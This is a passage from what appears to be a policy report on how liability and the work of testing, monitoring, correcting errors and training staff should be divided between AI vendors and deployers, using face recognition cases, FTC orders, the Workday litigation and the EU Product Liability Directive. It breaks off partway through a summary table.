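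The known cases fit this explanation. The ACLU counts 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face search, and in more than half of those cases a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. Nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person or how many wrongful arrests never became public, so these cases don't give an error rate. But they do show that telling officers to treat a match as a lead doesn't prevent a common kind of wrongful arrest, in which a witness mistakenly confirms the match. Detroit prevents such arrests by banning those based on a match and a line-up.

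The reply also makes it easy for each agency to pass responsibility to another. Pinellas blamed the investigating officer, while Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to proceed with a warrant belonged solely to the state attorney's office. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), Dillon originally also sued the Pinellas sheriff, but the amended complaint names only the city of Jacksonville Beach, the Jacksonville sheriff and two officers. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that FACES runs Idemia's algorithms, but Idemia is not a defendant either. This arrangement fits Saeri and colleagues' warning about an "accountability sink".

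So far the police have paid the settlements. Besides Detroit's settlement with Williams, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, a Georgia man who spent nearly a week in jail after a false match. Such payments give the police a reason to investigate more carefully, but they give suppliers little reason to change their products unless police customers demand it. A force could ask for software that rejects blurred or badly angled pictures and does not present similarity scores as percentages. Either change might have helped Dillon, because the investigator would have received no result, or at least no "93% match" to put in the warrant application.

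## When is the vendor held responsible, and can a contract shift the duty?

In most cases so far, the shop or police force using the system was held responsible, not the supplier. Regulators and courts have pursued vendors mainly for their own conduct, such as exaggerating a product's accuracy, building it from data they had no right to use, or taking over a decision that belonged to the customer. Vendors have usually escaped responsibility when a customer misused an otherwise lawful product. New EU rules will partly change this by making software companies liable for injuries that their defective products cause, even if the companies were not careless.

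### False claims about accuracy

IntelliVision, a California company, sells face recognition software to manufacturers and integrators that build it into their own products. It advertised the software as having "zero gender or racial bias" and being trained on millions of faces, and told trade customers that it was among the most accurate on the market. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company had no tests to support these claims, and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those images.

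NIST had tested IntelliVision's algorithms several times between 2019 and 2023, and the public results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. None of the algorithms was among the 100 best on false non-match rate, the share of comparisons in which software fails to recognise the same person in two pictures. That ranking does not cover false positives, but it contradicted the claim about accuracy. Any manufacturer considering the software could have looked it up.

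The FTC announced that the settlement bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The order became final in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). The company can still sell the same software if it drops the claims.

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering a building, and schools make up half of its business. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of everyone who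 enters sets off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning.

According to the FTC, no sensitivity setting would have delivered what Evolv had advertised. Evolv said a later, more sensitive setting would still miss some knives and cause more false alarms, and might require more staff. So although customers can adjust the sensitivity, as NBC Chicago reported, Evolv would have had difficulty blaming schools for choosing the wrong setting.

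The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Evolv, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The right to cancel could be worth a lot, since one Illinois district had spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. Holyoak (2024), then an FTC commissioner, supported the case but opposed letting schools cancel multi-year contracts unilaterally.

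The right to cancel did not cover schools that had piloted the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more, or had added more scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The FTC presumably thought these customers had seen how the scanners performed and had not relied on the advertising alone. A deployer that tests a product before buying it may therefore find it harder to argue later that the vendor misled it. Testing is still the better protection, because a school that discovers the problem during a pilot need not sign the contract.

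States can also sue over misleading statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) describes California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI. The state alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its AI, and that it knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The second allegation goes further than the FTC's cases against IntelliVision and Evolv, because a developer could not answer it by changing its advertising.

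### A product built unlawfully

Regulators held Clearview AI responsible for how it built its face search engine, which the Swedish and Canadian police had used. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They found that Clearview had no lawful basis for collecting people's photographs from the internet and turning their faces into biometric templates. The breach occurred before any customer ran a search, so it did not depend on how accurate the software was or how carefully the police used it.

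The vendor's liability did not protect its customers. The Dutch authority warned that organisations in the Netherlands would also break the law by using Clearview and could expect large fines. A deployer that buys an unlawful product may therefore be penalised for using it and also lose the product.

Fining a foreign vendor is easier than stopping it. When announcing its fine, the Dutch authority said earlier penalties had not changed Clearview's conduct and that it was looking into whether the company's directors could be personally liable. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the following year because the company's customers were law enforcement agencies outside the UK. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did apply.

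Clearview's finances have also limited what its victims can recover. The company could not afford a large cash payment, so a settlement that a US federal judge approved in March 2025 gives people whose faces it had collected a 23% stake in the company. How much they receive depends on how well the company does.

### When the vendor does the customer's job

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used hiring software from the US company Workday. He says they rejected every application, including one less than an hour after he submitted it at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

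US employment discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for its customers. But the laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, so Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had handed it their traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

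Lin distinguished software that applies an employer's own criteria in a "rote way" from software that takes part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part, and Workday's website had advertised that the product could automatically move candidates forward or dispose of their applications. It made no difference whether a person or an algorithm did this work, because earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not how the agent carried it out.

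At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who did not know would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. This is a good argument for holding a vendor liable when it controls a decision its customer cannot inspect. It is less persuasive when the employer has chosen the criteria and understands them.

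Lin was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. In May 2025, she preliminarily allowed other applicants to join the age claim. The law firm DWT (2025) explains that the standard for this step is low. In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, according to HR Dive.

In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. She held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own part in the discrimination (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). An applicant therefore need not first show that the employer is liable. Lin also held that the law could cover what Workday did at its California headquarters even when the applicant and the job were in another state. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its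 technology considers only qualifications (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse permission for nationwide class claims and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

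Workday is right that an applicant whom the software never scored has no claim about its scores. It is less convincing when it points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs get one of those two outcomes. To find out whether the software made a difference, an expert would have to compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants at both groups of employers. Neither side has done this. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

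The employers may still be liable even though Mobley sued their vendor. Sellers quotes a lawyer who says the federal employment regulator holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite. It rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

If the agency theory survives, vendors will have a reason to leave more of the decision to the customer, or at least to appear to. A face recognition vendor that sends alerts to guards is in a safer position than one whose system locks the door. But Lin was interpreting employment laws that expressly mention agents, so her ruling would not automatically help a wrongly accused shopper.

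### Supplying a tool that others misuse

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, since they could generate large numbers of detailed reviews whether or not they were true. Rytr settled, and the FTC's order banned it from offering any service for writing reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025).

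The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts that a company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive, and describes three situations in which courts and the agency have recognised this:

- The supplier writes deceptive marketing material that sellers then use.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

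The agency concluded that Rytr fitted none of them. The tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published them, or that Rytr knew of any illegal use. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the settlement, argued that the same theory would also make pencil and printer manufacturers liable.

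The comparison with pencils goes too far, because a pencil maker has no record of what its customers write. Rytr could have used its records to spot subscribers who were probably not writing about their own purchases. Even so, the FTC needed evidence that someone had used the tool to deceive people, and it did not allege that anyone had.

Vendors can still be liable if they know what a customer is doing. Rite Aid's staff had told a vendor about dozens of false alerts and poor camera images, so that vendor knew more about its customer's problems than the FTC showed Rytr knew. A case against the vendor would still be hard to bring, because a vendor can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing that the customer is using it unlawfully, and the older rulings on this theory mostly concern deception, not careless use.

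### What a contract can change

The contract often determines which of the two companies pays. A *warranty* is a promise about the product, for example that it will not exceed a certain error rate. In a *disclaimer*, the vendor states that it makes no such promise. A *liability cap* limits how much one company can recover from the other, often to a year's fees. In an *indemnity*, one company agrees to cover the other's losses from certain claims, such as a lawsuit by a wrongly accused customer. *Usage rules* define what the deployer may do with the product.

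A warranty's usefulness depends on the measurement it is based on. A vendor could truthfully promise "99% accuracy" even if most alerts were wrong, as they were in the imaginary shop with 20,000 visitors a day. The shop would do better to ask for a maximum number of false alerts per 10,000 visitors, at a stated threshold and watchlist size, and for a test with its own cameras.

Usage rules can prevent harm if the vendor enforces them. A face recognition vendor might ban customers from detaining anyone based only on an alert, and suspend those that do. If the vendor never checks, the rule mainly gives it something to cite in its defense after someone is harmed. The rule can also backfire, because a vendor that sees a customer breaking it and keeps supplying the product will struggle to claim it didn't know.

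These contract terms do not bind a regulator or anyone else who never agreed to them. The disclaimer in Rite Aid's contract did not stop the FTC from acting against Rite Aid, and in the Evolv case the agency changed the contracts by letting schools cancel them. An indemnity may not cover a fine, since some legal systems do not enforce a promise to pay another company's penalty.

There is little public evidence of what AI vendors and their business customers agree to. In early 2023, Lilian Edwards and colleagues studied the published terms of a range of generative AI providers for *Private Ordering and Generative AI*. They found that providers tried to present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines and social media platforms, even though their products generate the content. Their pilot study focused on copyright and data protection, so it cannot show how often vendors disclaim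 accuracy. A large customer may also negotiate better terms than the vendor publishes.

### Product liability for software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state must write it into national law. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, which means an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

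The Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The manufacturer is the company that develops the product, has somebody else develop it, or sells it under its own name or trademark. A chain of shops that sold a vendor's system under its own brand would count as a manufacturer even if it had written none of the code. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can usually claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

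A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, which uses were reasonably foreseeable and, as Blycha and colleagues note, the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. If a stabbing like the one in the Evolv case happened at a European school, the scanner could be safe enough without catching every knife, but a vendor that had advertised it as catching every weapon would have raised the level of safety people could expect.

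The vendor usually holds the evidence, so the Directive lets a claimant ask a court to order the vendor to disclose it. The claimant must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court then limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective, although the vendor can try to rebut this. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In a case under these rules, a vendor could not simply decline to discuss its training data on the grounds that it was commercially sensitive, as NEC did in the *Bridges* case.

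A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market or into service becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they don't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

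A shop that moves the match threshold within the range its vendor offers would probably not meet this test, because the vendor foresaw the change. A company that retrained a diagnostic model on new data and offered it for a different disease would probably meet it, but would not be liable for defects in parts its changes did not affect. An original manufacturer that keeps control of the product through updates remains responsible for defects the updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

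The Directive covers only certain kinds of damage, which is its main limitation for the cases in earlier sections. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. They cannot claim for discrimination, a breach of privacy or lost income from a missed job alone. Warren Rajah's removal from a supermarket would therefore not be covered unless it had caused him a medically recognised psychological injury. The rules will help patients injured by a faulty diagnostic tool more than most people misidentified by face recognition.

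Under the Directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person for damage the Directive covers. A warning also does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies can still agree among themselves who ultimately pays. For instance, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product may agree not to recover its losses from that company. This protects the small company's finances without reducing what the victim receives.

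### When one of the companies cannot pay

Suppose a court finds that an AI system caused a loss of 100,000, and that the vendor was 70% at fault and the deployer 30%. If both can pay, the victim receives the full 100,000. If one is insolvent, the result depends on whether the law lets the victim recover the whole loss from either company (joint and several liability) or limits each company's liability to its share of the fault.

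| Who can pay | Victim recovers under joint and several liability | Victim recovers if shares are limited to fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Vendor only | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Deployer only | 100,000 | 30,000 |

In these figures, an insolvent company is assumed to pay nothing and a solvent one to pay everything it owes. If the deployer is insolvent, joint and several liability makes the vendor pay the full 100,000, and its claim against the deployer for 30,000 is worthless. If liability follows fault, the victim bears the missing 30,000 instead. When the vendor is insolvent, joint and several liability makes the deployer pay 100,000 for an accident that was mostly the vendor's fault, while liability that follows fault leaves the victim with a loss of 70,000.

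If one company can't pay, it seems fairer to put the loss on another company that was partly at fault than on a victim who was not. The companies chose each other, and each could have checked whether the other was solvent or insured, while the victim usually had no such choice. But a company with a small share of the fault may then have to pay the entire bill because it is the only one with money, which could ruin a small shop. Many US states have limited joint and several liability for this reason, and Colorado generally holds each defendant liable only for its own share.

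When several companies are liable under the EU Directive, they are jointly and severally liable. A deployer that only uses a product is normally not liable under it, but the deployer's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. In the example, if the Directive covered the loss, a solvent vendor would owe the full 100,000 regardless of what the deployer could pay. If the vendor were insolvent, the victim might have to sue the deployer under ordinary national law and prove its carelessness.

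A contract changes what each company finally pays, but not the sums in the table. Suppose both companies are solvent, the victim recovers 100,000 from the deployer, and a liability cap limits the deployer's claim against the vendor to 20,000. The deployer then pays 80,000 and the vendor 20,000, the reverse of a split based on their shares of fault. If the deployer had instead given the vendor a full indemnity, the deployer would pay all 100,000.

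But an indemnity protects the vendor only to the extent that the deployer can pay. If the deployer becomes insolvent, the vendor must pay the victim the full 100,000 under joint and several liability and cannot recover any of it. A vendor that relies on indemnities from small customers therefore has a good reason to require them to buy insurance.

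## Who should test, monitor, correct false positives and train staff?

Liability rules and contracts settle who pays after an AI system harms someone, but developers and deployers also have to divide the work of preventing harm. For each of the four tasks, the party that has the necessary information and can act on it should take the lead, usually with help from the other.

### What a laboratory can measure

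Testing for false matches takes a very large collection of labelled faces and the ability to run the algorithm on them millions of times. Developers and NIST have both. Developers send NIST their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that the developers have never seen. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) describes the tests as free, independent and open to developers from any country. He also says they are not a certification.

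In early 2025 NEC had the lowest error rate in searches of 12 million police mugshots, at 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. By August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported ranking first in most of NIST's tests. It had cut its errors by more than 40% since its 2025 entry in the test that compares visa photographs with pictures taken at the border. Because rankings change this quickly, a shop needs the result for the version it is buying.

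A shop also needs to know how well the software works with its own cameras. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that London and South Wales police already knew their algorithm had done well in NIST's tests, but they still commissioned Mansfield's field test. At NEC's default threshold, the software missed about 15% of the volunteers in London, roughly 200 times the error rate in NIST's mugshot test. The two figures come from different versions of the software. The newer version would probably do better on the street, but people there do not stand still and face the camera as they do for a mugshot.

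Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a set of limits on pose, lighting, blur, resolution and other image features. In one strict example, the head may turn or tilt by only about five degrees. Outside the envelope, the software misses more people and may also produce more false matches. Both kinds of error can rise as the head turns away from the camera, and two different people can get a high similarity score if one of the images is tiny, such as 32 by 24 pixels. A camera hung too far from the door can therefore lead to false accusations. The vendor should make the software reject such images, and the shop should move the camera.

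### Errors that differ between groups

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains misses and false matches differently. Misses depend heavily on photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall or short people at an awkward angle. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. Too few training images of a group can cause this.

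These explanations suggest how to divide the work. A shop can fix its lighting and adjust its cameras. Only the developer can retrain the algorithm, although the shop can raise the threshold or buy a different product.

False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches of a database of about 350,000 people from four regions. In one example, the software wrongly matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as East European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. The database held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, giving the software more chances to find a lookalike, but that explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference.

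False match rates also vary with age. Grother reports that a 2023 algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. A shop that asked only for the average rate would not see this difference.

Buyers can use NIST's public tables to avoid the worst algorithms, but NIST warns that the rates in them do not apply to other databases. An example adapted from Grother's shows why. Suppose each comparison between two strangers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match if both belong to group A, and 1 in 10 million if both belong to group B. The software never falsely matches people from different groups, and the watchlist has 1,000 entries.

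| Who is on the watchlist | Group A visitors wrongly flagged | Group B visitors wrongly flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from A, 800 from B | 0.2% | 0.008% | 25 |
| 500 from each | 0.5% | 0.005% | 100 |
| 800 from A, 200 from B | 0.8% | 0.002% | 400 |

The software and the threshold are the same in every row. Neither the vendor nor the shop could have calculated these figures alone, because they depend on both the vendor's false match rates for each group and who was on the shop's watchlist.

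### How many trials does a test need?

A system that makes no errors in *n* independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials without an error | True rate could be up to | False alerts a day with 20,000 visitors |
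|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.2 |

If a test produces one error, the upper limit on the true error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*. British Transport Police's single false alert in 330,000 faces is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 0.0014%. This is strong evidence that false alerts were rare, although Big Brother Watch called the trial a failure because it found nobody on the watchlist.

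The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, which guides forces in England and Wales, suggests a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most situations. A Home Office trial of live face recognition for immigration enforcement had the same target. The system scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. When there are no false alerts in *n* scans, the true rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, which is 0.04% here, so the trial met its target. But if 10% of those people were Black, the trial included only 750 Black faces, and the same rule gives an upper limit of 0.4% for them, four times the target.

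The Home Office had planned to collect demographic data on anyone the system wrongly flagged. That data alone could not have revealed bias, for the same reason that the officer's review in *Bridges* could not.

Testing is harder for a small shop. One with 500 visitors a day would need six days to record 3,000 visits, many of them by the same regular customers. If those visits came from only 600 different people, the shop would have tested only 600 faces, and the limit would be 0.5%. Comparing groups would take far longer. The shop would also be testing the system on its own customers, although it could reduce the harm by telling staff not to act on alerts during the trial.

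The shop can test detection much more cheaply. It could add some volunteers to a test watchlist and have them walk in 50 times in total, at different hours and with the usual crowds. If the system caught them every time, the miss rate would probably be below 6%. If it missed ten, the shop would know something was wrong with the cameras, the pictures or the settings. The shop would learn less from 50 walks by a few people, so it should use as many volunteers as it can.

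The vendor should therefore lead testing for rare false matches, preferably through an independent laboratory, and give customers the results broken down by group, threshold and watchlist size. The deployer should test its own cameras and should not launch the system in untested conditions. The FTC imposed a similar duty on Rite Aid, ordering the retailer to consider whether earlier tests had used conditions like its own.

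Even a field test applies only to the settings it used. The National Physical Laboratory's testing suggested that the Metropolitan Police would wrongly flag about one person in 6,000 at a threshold of 0.60, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. The force has since reported a rate closer to one in 300,000, probably in part because it has used a stricter threshold of 0.64.

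### Monitoring: one shop's errors and everybody's

Once the system is running, the deployer's staff learn things no earlier test could have shown, such as whether the person at the door was the person on the watchlist and what happened next. The vendor can find out whether the same fault is appearing in hundreds of shops, but only if those shops report it.

Suppose 200 small shops use the same software, each has 500 visitors a day, and the software wrongly flags 0.01% of them. Each shop gets a false alert about every 20 days, and together they get about 70 a week. If an update triples the error rate, the average shop will get about one false alert a week, and a third will get none in the first week. Few managers would notice anything unusual, but the vendor would see the weekly total rise from 70 to 210.

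Updates can cause this kind of problem because, as NIST explains, the meaning of a threshold depends on the developer, the algorithm and often the version. A setting of 0.64 could be strict in one version and loose in the next. But keeping old software is also risky. When Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and another from 2025 found a strong match. The vendor should therefore offer regular updates and tell customers which new threshold corresponds to their old one. The deployer should repeat its camera test after each major update.

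The log should record two kinds of mistake separately. The College of Policing's *Terminology* distinguishes a false alert, which officers reject without approaching anyone, from a "confirmed false alert", which they discover only after engaging with the person. A guard can dismiss the first kind in a few seconds, but the second means an innocent customer has had at least an awkward conversation.

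For each alert, a shop could record:

- the time, camera, software version and threshold
- the similarity score and the number of the watchlist entry
- what each employee decided when comparing the faces
- what staff did, and whether the alert proved right, wrong or impossible to judge

It should also record how many faces each camera scanned, because 20 false alerts in 2,000 visits is a much higher error rate than 20 in 200,000. The option "impossible to judge" also matters, because incomplete notes in the New Zealand supermarket trial meant that the staff check could have failed anywhere from 13 to 117 times.

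Every month the shop could send the vendor its totals for each camera and software version, and describe any watchlist picture that has caused repeated errors. It should report a wrongful removal or arrest immediately. It can do all this without sending the vendor images of anyone's face. In return, the vendor should tell the shop how the shop's error rate compares with those of similar customers, which faults the vendor has found and when it expects to fix them.

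Sometimes the developer will need the images to find out why the software confused two people. The shop could ask misidentified customers for permission to share their images, but many would refuse. The developer would then have to look for the fault using its own test images.

Grother advises organisations that use face recognition to watch for differences in false positive rates, find out who is being matched with whom, and ask the developer to fix the algorithm if necessary. A shop that does not record customers' ethnicity cannot compare false positive rates between ethnic groups from its logs. It could rely on the vendor's tests for those comparisons and use the logs to look for bad cameras, bad pictures and sudden changes.

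### Who deals with a false positive?

The deployer should choose the threshold. Grother describes it as the owner's means of implementing a policy, and a shop setting that policy has to weigh missed offenders against wrongly stopped customers. To choose sensibly, the shop needs the vendor to disclose the error rates at each setting. The shop should also write down its reasons, since others may want the threshold lowered later, as police forces did with the Police National Database. The vendor should not display similarity scores as percentages, like the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case.

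The deployer's staff also have to check the match, since only they can see the customer, and the deployer should answer anyone they wrongly approach. Customers should not have to work out which company to ask, so a simple rule would be for the shop where the mistake happened to take the complaint, investigate it and reply, even if the software caused the mistake. The vendor would have to give the shop an explanation within a fixed number of days.

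A watchlist is harder to correct when several businesses share it, because the shop that reported the person has the evidence while the company that runs the list controls where the entry goes. The list operator should suspend a disputed entry everywhere as soon as it receives a complaint, and the shop that made the accusation should then have to support it or withdraw it. Offering the person a voucher doesn't remove a false accusation from other shops' systems. B&M offered Byron Long a £25 voucher after wrongly accusing him of theft, and he refused it, according to SmarterArticles.

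If the watchlist picture is clear and the camera is well placed but the software still confuses the same two people, the algorithm is probably at fault. The shop can raise the threshold or remove the entry to prevent further mistakes. The vendor should investigate, and should warn other customers if the problem is likely to affect them.

### How well do people check a match?

Training is mainly the deployer's job, since it hires the staff and decides what they do after an alert. But most people are bad at comparing strangers' faces. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, review earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Average accuracy was often only 70–80%, and guessing would usually have given 50%.

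Experience did not necessarily help people match faces. Supermarket cashiers, notaries and passport officers did about as well as people with no training. In one study German passport officers beat novices, but those who had been in the job longest did worse, which may mean that their initial training helped but its effect faded. Professional face examiners do much better, and so do "super-recognisers", people with an unusual talent for faces. Even so, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that professional examiners have averaged error rates of around 30% in simulated searches, and that it is unclear whether training can meaningfully improve this ability.

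People are worse still at spotting mismatches when they are rare. In an experiment that Mueller and colleagues describe, participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Better software could therefore make the human check weaker. In the imaginary shop with 20 false alerts and 4.5 true ones a day, a guard who missed a quarter of the false ones would stop five innocent people a day. If the vendor improved the software until only one alert in ten was false, the guard would see a false alert every other day but might miss half of them. The guard would then stop an innocent person about once every four days, a 20-fold reduction in wrongful stops from a 40-fold reduction in false alerts.

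### How far does the machine's suggestion sway them?

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with on-screen labels such as "same" or "different". Most of the labels were right, but in all three experiments people made more mistakes when the label was wrong. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, a 2020 study, similarly found that people judged two faces to be more alike after being told that software had matched them.

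The researchers in both studies invented the software's answers. Mueller and colleagues instead used a real system that got all 160 of their test pairs right, including the 16 mismatches. In their first two experiments, 110 people from London judged each pair alone and then again with the system's answer. Participants knew the system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Anyone who had accepted all its answers would have got a perfect score, but nobody did. Participants were about equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only the verdict. Those who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

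People can therefore trust a machine both too much and too little. Mueller and colleagues summarise five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which accurate software improved most people's performance, but people using the software still did far worse than the software alone. Participants accepted some of its mistakes and overruled many of its correct answers.

Stewart and Kukucka tested a situation closer to a police search. They showed 149 Americans a picture of a suspect and three lookalikes, supposedly found by software, with randomly assigned "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.21 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.20. But the scores did not affect whom they identified as the culprit. The three faces received 34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6% of the identifications.

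That result is mildly reassuring about scores, but most participants did badly on an attention check, so some may not have taken in the scores. More worrying, 110 of the 149 picked somebody, even though all three candidates were presumably innocent. Presenting the search results as a short list of possible culprits may have encouraged them to choose.

In a second task, the researchers described one randomly chosen candidate as having committed similar crimes before, and participants misidentified that person most often. This matters for shops because every face on a security watchlist comes with an accusation. The vendor could design the screen to show only the two faces at first, and reveal the alleged offence after staff have decided whether they match.

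### Is a human in the loop enough?

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve a machine's output before anyone acts on it. The experiments suggest that this check catches many mistakes but misses too many for a shop to rely on it alone. False alerts in real use may also be harder to spot than ordinary mismatches. Mueller and colleagues report that people and software tend to struggle with the same pairs of faces, so a guard would often confuse the same strangers that the software does.

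A second checker helps less than one might expect. If two guards each miss 25% of false alerts independently, both will miss the same false alert only about 6% of the time. But earlier research covered in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* found that pairs did no better than their better member, or did worse than independent errors would predict. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* adds that being told another person's answer can sway people, even when that answer is invented. Two employees should therefore decide separately before comparing their answers.

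The New Zealand trial offers some evidence in favour of human checks. Staff did not confirm 534 of the 1,742 alerts, and the regulator's inquiry found at most 13 clear failures of the two-person check. If all 534 were false, staff caught about 98% of the false alerts, far more than the experiments suggest. They may have done better because they could look at a real person instead of a single photograph. But some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been correct, and a store might never have learned of a mistake unless the customer protested.

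The Sainsbury's case shows that a check can fail even when someone carries it out. According to SmarterArticles, an employee looked back and forth between her phone and Warren Rajah's face before nodding to her colleagues. If the phone showed the picture from the alert, she compared the faces and still got it wrong.

Some errors will get through, so training should cover how to approach customers as well as how to compare faces. Staff who start by offering help, and who know they may have the wrong person, will do less harm than staff who start with an accusation.

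The deployer should also give staff a short face-matching test and assign the checks to those who do well. The vendor can supply examples of its software's typical mistakes. It could also add a feature that occasionally sends staff a practice alert with the wrong face. Staff would then see mismatches more often, and the deployer would learn how many they miss. The system would have to reveal that the alert was practice before anyone approached a customer.

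### The four tasks divided

The table splits testing in two because the algorithm and the site need different tests.

| Task | Lead party | What the other party owes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the algorithm | Vendor, through an independent laboratory | The deployer describes its cameras, visitors and planned watchlist | False match rates can differ 200-fold between groups, and 3,000 error-free trials still allow a rate of 0.1% |
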